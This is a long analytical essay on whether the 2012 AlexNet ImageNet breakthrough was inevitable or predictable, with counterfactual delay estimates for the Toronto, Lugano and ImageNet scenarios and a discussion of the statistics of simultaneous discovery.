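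The most interesting entrant in the 2010 ImageNet competition was a team from MIT that included Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former doctoral student of Hinton's who later co-wrote the dropout paper. Its name, "hminmax", apparently refers to a model of the brain's visual system that alternates filtering with max-pooling but does not learn by backpropagation. The team's best entry combined several kinds of image measurement and had an error of 54.4%. Salakhutdinov had the ImageNet photographs and knew as much as almost anyone about deep networks, but his team did not submit a deep network trained on raw pixels.

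The 2011 entries are less well documented. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the methods of the two winning teams, Xerox and Amsterdam, but not those of the University of Tokyo or Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Both had used hand-designed features in 2010, and Tokyo used them again in 2012, so it is very unlikely that either team entered a deep network in 2011 that has since been forgotten.

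The lack of deep network entries may mean that nobody thought of training one on ImageNet, which would support the view that the date depended on particular people. It may also mean that people tried and failed. Most of those who registered in 2010 never submitted anything, and the published results don't include abandoned attempts.

### Why Toronto entered

Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet had far more labelled photographs than any other collection. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who had what Hsu calls "a keen ability to wring maximum performance out of GPUs", to train a convolutional network on it. Krizhevsky had already written his program for CIFAR-10 and extended it to use several GPUs at once. Hinton had been unenthusiastic about ImageNet, despite Malik's advice to use vision researchers' own datasets.

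Sutskever's part seems the easier of the two to replace, because LeCun had the same idea and proposed it to his group. The hard part was persuading a particular person to do the work, and Sutskever happened to ask a fellow student who was able to do it and willing to spend a year on it.

Krizhevsky was harder to replace. His program did roughly ten times as much arithmetic per card per hour as the Lugano group's, if that group was using a single card, and many of the 2013 teams relied on his code or copied his design. But someone else could have written a good program. Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai won in 2013, trained his networks on GPUs using an approach that Russakovsky and colleagues trace to his own 2011 paper. New York therefore had some GPU software before AlexNet, even if Hinton was right that Krizhevsky's was much better.

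The hardware also depended on a decision by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to spend billions of dollars making graphics cards programmable for other uses, which few customers wanted at the time. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after peaking in 2009. Nvidia refused to give Hinton a free card even after he had publicly recommended its products.

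Huang's persistence probably mattered a great deal after 2012, but less for the breakthrough itself. If Nvidia had abandoned CUDA in 2009, the cards and software it had already released would still have worked. Microsoft researchers had also trained a convolutional network on a graphics card in 2006, before CUDA existed.

### Why Lugano stayed out

IDSIA, in Lugano, had two clear opportunities to enter ImageNet. In 2011, the organizers released the training images on 20 June and extended the deadline to 20 October, which left IDSIA about eleven weeks after its win in San Jose. In 2012, its network won the cell-detection contest twenty days before the ImageNet deadline.

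Schmidhuber does not explain why his group passed over ImageNet, either in his anniversary essay or in his account of the cell-detection contest. Large images alone evidently did not put the group off, since in the contest account he stresses that the network could find objects in images about 2,000 pixels square.

Its other projects suggest an explanation. In 2011 the group was also working with the steelmaker ArcelorMittal to find defects in steel. After his contest wins, Cireşan told NVIDIA that he was "looking for new interesting applications", and one of his projects at the time was a system for following trails. The group might well have found it more rewarding to look for steel defects or cancer cells than to name a thousand kinds of object for no practical purpose. That would also explain why it did not enter in 2013, when everyone knew that the method worked.

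If this is right, the group stayed out of ImageNet as a matter of taste, and another professor or postdoc in Lugano might have chosen differently. But an ImageNet entry would also have required far more computing time than any of the contests the group did enter.

### The earliest date a network could have won

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. Stallkamp and colleagues report that IDSIA used four cards of the same model for the traffic-sign contest of January 2011. A university laboratory therefore had the necessary hardware twenty months before the 2012 ImageNet deadline, and the photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest were already available.

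The speedups that the Lugano group measured allow a comparison with other hardware. Its program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a card of the previous generation, and 10 to 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. The GTX 580 was slightly faster than the GTX 480, so these figures slightly understate its advantage over older cards. Krizhevsky's test on CIFAR-10 suggests that networks with hyperbolic tangents take about six times as long to train as networks with ReLU. The table gives the time to train one network of AlexNet's size, assuming the work divides perfectly among the cards.

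| Hardware | With ReLU | With hyperbolic tangents |
|---|---|---|
| Four GTX 580 cards | About 3 days | About 17 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards | 5 to 6 days | About a month |
| Two cards of the previous generation | 11 to 17 days | 2 to 3 months |
| One ordinary processor | 4 months to nearly 2 years | 2 to 11 years |

A single training run was possible on an ordinary processor, but Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting his network and retraining it. His hardware was fast enough for about 65 full runs one after another in that time. On a processor, he could have done three at most. A laboratory with fifty processors could have tried fifty versions side by side, but it would have waited four months or more for the results. With two cards of the previous generation, Krizhevsky could have done 20 to 30 runs in a year, which would have been slow but workable.

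A smaller network could also have won. Toronto trained a roughly half-size version on one card, which took slightly longer than training the full network on two. Its top-5 error on the 2010 test was about 18%, compared with 28.2% for the contest winner. About six days of training on one card was therefore enough to win by ten percentage points. On a card of the previous generation, the training would have taken two to three weeks, if the network fitted into the card's memory.

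Limited memory would have made it harder for IDSIA to train a network the size of AlexNet, but would not have prevented it. The Toronto team used GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes each. The standard version had 1.5, and Stallkamp and colleagues do not record which version IDSIA owned. AlexNet's 61 million weights take up about 244 megabytes at four bytes each. Training in batches of 128 images also requires storing the outputs of 650,000 units for each image, which takes another 333 megabytes, and the program needs more space for error signals and past weight updates. IDSIA's program updated its weights after every image, so it would have needed less than 3 megabytes to store the outputs.

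Lugano's main problem was speed. At a tenth of Toronto's rate, training a network the size of AlexNet on one card would have taken 110 days with ReLU and 660 days, or nearly two years, with the hyperbolic tangents the group used. Splitting the network across the group's four cards could have cut the 660 days to five and a half months, but someone would have had to rewrite the program to do that. The half-size version would still have needed about a year on one card.

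IDSIA had the GPUs and the general design, but these figures show that it would have needed a much faster program, and probably ReLU as well, to win on ImageNet. It is therefore rather misleading to say that the group had the method and did not enter. Cireşan was clearly capable of writing a faster program, but it would have taken months of work on a problem that, as far as anyone can tell, did not interest him.

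The 2010 contest came too early for anyone to enter a GPU convolutional network. Li announced it in April, and the name of Xerox's results file suggests that entries were due around the middle of August. That left about four months to write the software, choose a design and train the network, which was very little time even for someone who started on the first day.

A team using a GPU convolutional network could have won the ImageNet contest of October 2011. If it had started in January 2011 with GTX 580 cards and the 2010 contest's photographs, it would have had nine months, compared with the year or so that Krizhevsky took. It would probably have done less well against its rivals than AlexNet did in 2012, because nobody had yet published dropout, but averaging the predictions of several networks might have been just enough to win.

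October 2011 is therefore the earliest realistic date, only a year before the actual win. Once the photographs and the graphics cards were both available, someone succeeded within two years, so the idea was not overlooked for long.

### How long the breakthrough could have been delayed

The estimates below are judgements. "Breakthrough" here means a convolutional network clearly beating hand-designed features on photographs of many kinds of object. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true delay.

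| What is missing | Delay | New date | Chance of a delay of two years or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto's entry | 1 to 2 years | 2013–2014 | About 80% |
| Krizhevsky and his program | 1 to 3 years | 2013–2015 | About 65% |
| The Toronto and Lugano groups, from 2009 | 1 to 4 years | 2013–2016 | About 50% |
| ImageNet | 1½ to 4 years | 2014–2016 | About 35% |

If Sutskever had never raised the subject, the best entry of 2012 would have been Tokyo's, with an error of 26.2%. Krizhevsky's program for CIFAR-10 would still have been public, and speech researchers would still have been switching to deep networks. LeCun would still have wanted to enter, and Google would still have held the record on the full ImageNet collection. By the estimate in the table, some group would have had a 45% chance of winning clearly in 2013 and, if nobody did, a 65% chance in 2014, when cards were faster and more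 people had heard about the success in speech. The chance that nobody would have succeeded by the end of 2014 is therefore 0.55 × 0.35, or about 19%.

A figure much above 45% for the first year would be hard to defend, because every group outside Toronto had access to suitable graphics cards and photographs between January 2011 and September 2012, and none succeeded. A much lower figure would not account for how many of those groups were working on related problems. If the chances were 60% in the first year and 80% in the second, the chance of success by the end of 2014 would rise to 92%.

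In this scenario, Li might also have stopped running the contest after a third year without progress. A group could still have published a record result, as Google did, but the other teams would have had less reason to notice.

Losing Krizhevsky altogether would be worse, because his public program would disappear too. Someone else would have to write fast code and make the many small decisions he spent a year on. A 30% chance of success in 2013, and 50% in 2014 if that failed, seem reasonable, which gives 65% within two years. Zeiler's software is the main reason these estimates aren't lower.

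If the whole Toronto group had disappeared in 2009 along with the Lugano group, nobody would have published the 2010 paper that made ReLU popular, nobody in Toronto would have invented dropout, and the success in speech recognition would have come later. The New York group had a partial substitute for ReLU, the absolute value of a hyperbolic tangent, but this function still flattens out for large inputs, so it would not have made training much faster.

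Researchers in Lugano estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, hardware takes 2.6 to 3.9 years to become six times faster, so losing ReLU would have delayed the breakthrough by that long at most. The delay could have been shorter, because other people could have found ReLU, bought more cards or waited a month for each result instead of a week. Google could have afforded six times as many machines immediately.

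Most of the delay in this scenario comes from Toronto's absence. The New York group was already giving up pre-training for its own reasons, so removing Lugano would not have slowed it much. Lugano's results may have encouraged people elsewhere, but no step towards ImageNet clearly depended on them. If the chances of success in the four contests from 2013 to 2016 were 25%, 35%, 45% and 50%, the overall chance of success would be about even by 2014 and 87% by 2016.

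The scenario without ImageNet depends on what researchers could have used in its place. Most of the sizes below come from Russakovsky and colleagues.

| Collection | Size | Drawback as a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 21,738 images in 20 classes | Too small |
| SUN2012 | 16,873 images | Too small |
| LabelMe | Hundreds of thousands of images | No standard names for the objects |
| LotusHill | 636,748 images and video frames | Not free |
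| TinyImages | 80 million images | Tiny pictures with unchecked labels |
| COCO | Over 328,000 images in 91 classes | Not available until 2014 |

None of these could have replaced ImageNet in 2012. The best candidate is COCO, a collection of photographs in which people outlined and named every object. It has only about a quarter as many photographs as the ImageNet contest, but it marks 2.5 million objects, and a program can cut out each one and use it as a separate picture. Each label picks one of 91 classes, which takes about 6.5 bits, so the labels supply up to 16 million bits, compared with 12 million for the ImageNet contest. The true figure is lower because some classes are much more common than others, but COCO could plausibly have supported a network nearly as large as AlexNet.

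If COCO had appeared on schedule, the breakthrough would have come in late 2014 or 2015. But COCO's creators worked in a field that ImageNet had already changed, and without ImageNet as an example they might have built a smaller dataset or built it later. That possibility is the main reason for the upper end of the range.

Several things could have shortened the delay. Sutskever and Krizhevsky would still have been looking for a large dataset, and they might have tried TinyImages despite its unreliable labels, since a network can learn from labels that are only mostly right. A company could have used private photographs. Another group could have started paying people on Mechanical Turk to label images in 2010 and finished by 2012, since the same work had taken Li's group two years. Nobody is known to have planned any of these, whereas LeCun had asked people to enter the ImageNet contest.

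By these estimates, ImageNet was harder to replace than either group of network builders. A delay of more than two years was more likely than not without the dataset, but fairly unlikely if the only change had been that the Toronto group stayed out. The case that the date depended on one person is therefore strongest for Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet and was not working on neural networks.

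### What would narrow the ranges

The organisers' registration lists would help most with the first two scenarios. Researchers had to register to download the contest data in 2011, so the lists should show which neural network groups had the photographs before AlexNet. A win in 2013 becomes more likely if people from New York, Montreal or Google had downloaded the photographs and started training, and less likely if one of those groups had trained a large convolutional network for months and given up.

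LeCun's students could say when he asked them to enter the ImageNet competition and why they refused. A student who was too busy in early 2012 might have agreed a year later, but one who thought the idea was hopeless would probably have refused again. Cireşan could say whether the Lugano group ever considered ImageNet and whether its program could have handled the photographs in a reasonable time.

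An experiment could also provide evidence. Someone could run the New York group's September 2012 software on a GTX 580 and measure how long it takes to train a network half the size of AlexNet. If training took a week, a New York win in 2013 would look likely, while six months would mean that the group still had to do most of Krizhevsky's work.

The ImageNet scenario is the easiest to test. Researchers could train networks like AlexNet on a half, a quarter and a tenth of the contest's photographs, train Fisher vector systems on the same images, and find out when the network stops winning. If it still wins clearly with 300,000 photographs, a much smaller labelling project would have been enough, and the estimated delay without ImageNet falls towards a year or two. If it needs most of the 1.2 million, the upper end of the range becomes more likely.

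## What simultaneous discovery says about predictability

The Lugano group won in San Jose and the Toronto group won ImageNet within fourteen months of each other, using networks of the same general design. Sociologists have argued for a century, with fairly good evidence, that when separate groups make nearly the same discovery at nearly the same time, it was bound to happen around then. Some people also conclude that an alert observer could have predicted the discovery, but that claim needs separate evidence, and there is much less of it.

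### Multiples and singletons

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). According to AcaWiki's short summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, but is "unknowable in advance".

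Ogburn thought that once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once. He also admitted that nobody could describe the conditions behind an invention fully enough to predict when it would happen. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, but also many other things.

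Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and the rest "singletons". He argued in 1961 that singletons were the exceptions that needed explaining. He wrote that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Scientists usually drop a problem once someone else has published the answer, so a singleton may be a discovery that others would have made if the first publication hadn't stopped them. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

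The theory is also hard to refute. If multiples support it and singletons are multiples cut short by news of the first discovery, no list of discoveries can count against it. A test needs cases where news of a discovery could not travel, and Clancy describes two in *How common is independent discovery?*. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists cited the other side's papers 85% less. The two sides' papers differed more in subject each year, so the two sides did not go on making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

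So people can fail to make a discovery for decades even though others elsewhere have shown that it is possible. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which are "poorly identified" because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that some discoveries would stop being inevitable if funders supported only one group per problem to avoid duplication.

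Simple arithmetic supports him. If each group working on a problem has a 30% chance of solving it in the next few years, two groups give a 51% chance of a solution, three give 66% and five give 83%. Each extra group adds less than the one before, but going from one group to five still makes an unlikely solution likely.

Merton also thought that other people would eventually make the same discoveries as a genius, but that it would take several of them. This fits the Toronto case rather well. Without Krizhevsky, LeCun would still have had the idea of entering ImageNet and Zeiler would still have had some GPU software, but nobody else had yet combined all the pieces.

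### How many discoveries nobody makes

Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of making a certain discovery, and no group influences another. On average there will be one success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. With 100 groups at 1% each, the average is still one success, and the chance that all of them fail is 37%. As the groups become more numerous and their individual chances shrink, the chance of no success settles at e^(−m), where m is the average number of successes and e is about 2.718. The chance of exactly k successes is

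e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution.

| Average number of successes | Nobody succeeds | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

With an average of 3 successes, the discovery is nearly certain and usually happens more than once. With an average of 1, it happens more than once about a quarter of the time, and more than a third of the time nobody makes it. A multiple discovery is therefore fairly weak evidence that the average was high, because two or more successes are only about three times as likely with an average of 3 as with an average of 1.

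We can roughly estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made from a list of those that several people made independently. If the number of discoverers per possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, discoveries with three discoverers are m/3 times as common as those with two. Ogburn and Thomas's list has about 90 entries with two names and about 35 with three, which implies a mean of about 1.2 and a 30% chance that nobody makes a given discovery.

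The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached a similar figure with a fuller analysis of Ogburn and Thomas's list, Merton's and one of his own. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, he puts the chance of no discovery at over a third. He calls these missing discoveries "nulltons". He also suspects that historians overlook many multiples with only a few discoverers. If they miss doubles more often than triples, the true average is lower and nulltons are even more common.

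Simonton compared three explanations for why people independently make the same discovery: the spirit of the times, individual genius and chance. He tested them on 579 such discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times. He concluded that luck plays too large a part for either the "great genius" theory or the theory of inevitable progress to be right.

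His figure for nulltons is less certain than his case for chance. He later ran six computer simulations of discovery, with complications such as scientists hearing of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of doubles and triples but gave different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. We therefore can't determine that number, which matters most for inevitability, from the historical lists.

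A single average probably does not fit every problem either. Ogburn and Thomas's list has about a dozen entries with five or more names, whereas an average of 1.2 would produce about three. Some of the extra names reflect disputed claims, as with the thermometer, which has eight names. But famous problems also attract more people, so they are less likely to go unsolved than the average suggests.

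### Four groups and their waiting times

Suppose four groups are racing toward the same result, and each succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year, so any one alone would take two years on average. Together they succeed at a rate of 2 a year, and the average wait for the first success is six months. Removing one group lowers the rate to 1.5 a year and lengthens the average wait to eight months.

Losing one group delays the breakthrough by only two months on average because, three times out of four, another group would have won anyway. If the missing group is the one that would have won, the runner-up takes another eight months on average. The larger figure is the relevant one for AlexNet because the question is what would have happened without the group that actually won.

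These rates are too optimistic for ImageNet. Groups outside Toronto had access to suitable cards and photographs for the twenty months from January 2011 to September 2012. If three groups had each succeeded at a rate of 0.5 a year, there would have been a 92% chance of at least one win, but none won. The earlier estimate of a 45% chance that some other group would have won in 2013 corresponds to a combined rate of about 0.6 a year. At that rate, there is a 37% chance of no success in twenty months, so the estimate is consistent with the record.

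### When the groups are not independent

All these calculations assume that one group's success or failure doesn't affect another's. Suppose the average number of successes depends on something every group needs, such as a large labelled dataset. If the average is 5 with the dataset and 1 without it, and the dataset has an even chance of existing, the overall average is 3. If the groups were independent, an average of 3 would mean a 5% chance that they all fail. Because they all depend on the dataset, the chance is the average of 0.7% and 37%, or about 19%. Uncertainty about a shared need like this always makes complete failure more likely than the simple formula implies. The groups close to AlexNet shared the ImageNet photographs, Nvidia's cards and, in many cases, a faith in learning from unlabelled images.

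Reading other people's papers can lead to more successes that look independent but aren't. Thomas Hancock, like Charles Goodyear, developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but he apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Similarly, most of the sixteen ImageNet teams that used convolutional networks in 2013 took them up after seeing AlexNet's results.

News of a success can also stop people from finishing their own work. Two of Simonton's critics, Brannigan and Wanner, argued that this makes multiples rarer than pure chance would. In that case, the number of discoverers would vary less from case to case than in a Poisson distribution, where the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Simonton replied that the variance and mean are nearly equal in all three lists, and that any small difference is in the direction of more variance,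 not less. That is good evidence against a strong stopping effect, but not evidence that one discovery encourages another, because the numbers would also vary more if some problems attracted more people.

### How often people discover the same thing

Measured rates of simultaneous discovery vary greatly. Clancy collected studies of ordinary papers and patents, while the writer Brian Potter counted major inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025).

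| Evidence | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents in disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |
| 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% to 55% |

The 1966 figure comes from asking scientists whether anyone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. About 1.2% said yes, and Clancy doubled this because scientists are, on average, halfway through a project when asked. The protein figure is the most reliable of the figures for papers. Researchers deposit a structure in a shared database before they publish it, so two teams working on the same protein both leave a record even if only one becomes famous.

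Importance explains much of the difference between ordinary papers and major inventions, because people compete for the problems they expect to matter. Proteins that more than one team solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2% to 3% chance each year of making a missed discovery, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. For an important discovery with a 10% chance each year, that falls to 12%. But even at 10% a year, the chance that someone else makes it within two years is only 19%. The corresponding estimate for ImageNet without Toronto was about 80%. That estimate is based on particular groups that already had most of the parts, which an average over many discoveries cannot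 take into account. Still, the gap between 19% and 80% is a good reason not to raise the estimate further.

The figures for inventions also depend on what counts as the same invention. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, but he probably never built it and almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the day. Potter counted such descriptions if the mechanism was plausible. By that rule, 105 of his 190 inventions had more than one independent source, but only 72 had more than one version that worked or nearly worked. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that "almost all" significant technologies have near-simultaneous inventors and that many of the exceptions began as accidents. Even under his generous rule, Potter's count supports that claim much less than one might expect.

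Ogburn and Thomas had the same trouble in 1922. They listed Archimedes and Simon Stevin together for the principle of hydrostatics, though the two men lived about 1,800 years apart. They also listed Kant and Laplace together for the theory of how the solar system formed, while admitting that Laplace had worked out his version in much more scientific detail.

Whether the Lugano and Toronto networks count as a simultaneous discovery depends on how broadly the discovery is described. Both groups built a deep convolutional network, trained it on graphics cards and beat all rivals at recognising images, but by October 2012 only the Toronto group had done this with large photographs of a thousand kinds of object. With a broader description, more discoveries count as simultaneous and forecasting is easier, but the forecasts are less useful. In 2010, it would have been safe to predict that neural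 networks would improve at recognising images, but that prediction would not have given anyone a reason to drop hand-designed features.

### Inevitable without being predictable

An event was close to inevitable if it would probably have happened without a particular person or group, but it was predictable only if an observer could have given it a high probability using only what people knew beforehand.

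ImageNet was predictable but not inevitable. In 2008, anyone who knew how fast Li's workers were labelling photographs could have estimated when the collection would be ready. But nobody else is known to have been building one like it, and without Li it might have come years later. By contrast, few people expected AlexNet, though several other groups might have produced a similar result without it.

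It is also easier to forecast what will happen than when it will happen or who will do it. An observer who knew the exact rates of the four equally able groups could be 98% sure that at least one would succeed within two years, but would guess the winner wrong three times out of four. The average wait would be six months, but the middle 80% of possible waits would run from about three weeks to fourteen months.

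An observer in 2011 would not have known the rates, or even whether the method would work on ImageNet. The four-group calculation leaves out the second uncertainty, which was the main one at the time.

### What an observer could have known in late 2011

Some researchers had published encouraging predictions. In 2010, Behnke's group in Bonn wrote that its GPU program would let convolutional networks learn from large natural photographs. The Lugano group wrote that its networks seemed to be the best image recognisers "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". ImageNet had been free to download for two years by then, so a reader could have predicted that such networks would do well on it.

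The Lugano sentence comes closest to a correct forecast, but it is more impressive as a summary of results. It has no date and does not specify how large a dataset would be sufficient. Nobody could have proved it wrong, because a failure on ImageNet could have meant that 1.2 million photographs were too few. The Lugano group also did not enter the 2011 or 2012 ImageNet contests, so it apparently did not treat the sentence as a reason to do so.

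Researchers also had good reasons to doubt neural networks. By the 1990s, LeCun's networks worked so well on handwriting that at one point they read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI. But neural networks did poorly when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on. Timothy Lee, who wrote the article, took an AI course as a graduate student at Princeton in autumn 2008, while Li's group was assembling ImageNet in the same building, and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

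Experienced vision researchers had already seen convolutional networks succeed on small images of characters and then fail on photographs. In late 2011, they could easily have expected the same to happen after the Lugano team's wins in Chinese handwriting and traffic sign recognition. Faster GPUs and more labeled images led to a different outcome this time, but observers in 2011 had to judge in advance whether these would be enough.

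A fair forecast had to combine two uncertain events. Suppose a careful observer gave a 60% chance that a large convolutional network would win the ImageNet contest if a capable group tried it, and a 60% chance that such a group would try by the end of 2013. The chance of both is 36%. The two estimates are judgements, and someone else could defend an overall chance of 20% or 50%, but 90% is hard to defend using only what was in print.

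The win was about seven times as likely under a forecast of 36% as under one of 5%, so it is strong evidence that people who dismissed the idea were too confident. It was only two and a half times as likely under a forecast of 90% as under one of 36%, so this one success can't show that a sensible person should have been almost sure.

The evidence improved quickly in 2012. The Lugano group cut its CIFAR-10 error by about 40% in February, and by July the Toronto group had reported beating the best published system on the 2010 ImageNet data. A win in that autumn's contest was then a reasonable bet. Yet Li at first did not believe the contest scores. So the shock in Florence is a poor measure of how unpredictable the result was by then. Some of the shock came from experts who had not read a paper on neural networks, or had not believed it.

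### The trend before AlexNet

A forecaster could have extrapolated from earlier contest results without relying on anyone's opinion. The research group AI Impacts did this retrospectively in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) to estimate how many years of progress at the old rate AlexNet had delivered at once.

The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 percentage points in a year. A year later, AlexNet reached 16.4%, 9.4 points lower. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken about 3.9 years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

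Percentage points may be the wrong scale, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore also used the logarithm of the error, which counts each halving equally, and one divided by the error, which counts each halving more than the last. The changes below follow from the three error rates and match AI Impacts' results.

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to AlexNet | Years ahead of trend |
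|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error, base 2 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 divided by the error in percent | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for, so AlexNet was not a very large break by that group's standard. Still, simple extrapolation would not have predicted the jump. Extrapolating on any of the three scales gives an error of 23% to 24% for 2012, and doesn't reach 16.4% until between 2015 and 2018.

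The line goes through only two data points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". On the simplest scale, AlexNet would have been only a year and a half ahead if the 2011 winner had scored one point better, and more than six years ahead if it had scored one point worse. Only four teams entered in 2011, so one more entrant could have changed the answer that much. The PASCAL VOC contest had run since 2005, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* notes, but it used far fewer images and classes, so its scores could not simply have extended the line backwards.

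More data of the same kind would not have helped much in predicting AlexNet, because both winners used hand-designed features and the line measured how fast those features were improving. They kept improving, to 22.4% in 2013, a little more slowly than the line implied. To foresee AlexNet, a forecaster had to notice a different method catching up on other datasets and guess that it would carry over. On CIFAR-10, the most relevant of those datasets, Lugano's published record in late 2011 was less than one point better than the previous record, so even there the evidence was weak until February 2012.

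### Why near misses make poor forecasts

In hindsight, groups that were close to the breakthrough are easy to find. The Bonn group had a GPU program and wanted to use large photographs, and the New York group was giving up pre-training. These facts stand out now because AlexNet turned out to need the same things, but in 2010 many other projects seemed just as promising.

Unsupervised pre-training is the clearest example of a method that several good groups pursued but that didn't produce the breakthrough in image recognition. By 2010, groups in Toronto, New York and Stanford were all working on it and had set records with it. In 2011, Google joined in and set a record on the full ImageNet collection after training on unlabelled video. AlexNet looks foreseeable because several good groups were close. The same reasoning would have led to a confident forecast that the breakthrough would come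 from unlabelled images, but AlexNet used none.

This forecast was arguably wrong only in its details. Pre-training and AlexNet both involved deep networks on fast hardware, so an observer who predicted success for deep networks in general would have been right either way. That broader prediction was probably the best anyone could have made with some confidence in 2010, but it would not have helped a vision researcher decide which program to write, or a funder judge whether to expect results in two years or ten.

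Measuring how well a cluster of near misses predicts a breakthrough requires counting the clusters that led to nothing. A historian could list every method with which at least two groups had set records in the vision papers of 2005 to 2011, then check how many of those methods became dominant within three years. If most did, a cluster of near misses is a useful signal. If only one in five did, an observer who saw several groups getting close should have expected failure. Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't answer this because they are compiled from successes.

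Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are working on them. Potter is less worried, because the overall rate of simultaneous discovery on his list is high even though the list includes electrical induction, which people recognised as important only later. He calls this weak evidence. Convolutional networks on ImageNet fell somewhere in between, because Sutskever and LeCun expected a great deal from them but most vision researchers expected nothing.

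Understanding one surprise well is not much help in predicting the next. Twelve years after AlexNet, Lee warned in Understanding AI against turning its success into a new dogma, and thought there was at least a chance that making models larger would stop improving them within a few years. By late 2026, progress had sped up instead.

Researchers' behaviour is better evidence of how predictable the breakthrough was than anything they wrote. A win on ImageNet would bring fame, the photographs were free and a suitable graphics card cost a few hundred dollars. If the result had been easy to foresee, several neural network groups should have raced for it. Some may have had other interests, as the Lugano group apparently did, but LeCun offered the project to his students and they turned it down. Of the six teams that entered in 2012, only Toronto's submitted a deep network.
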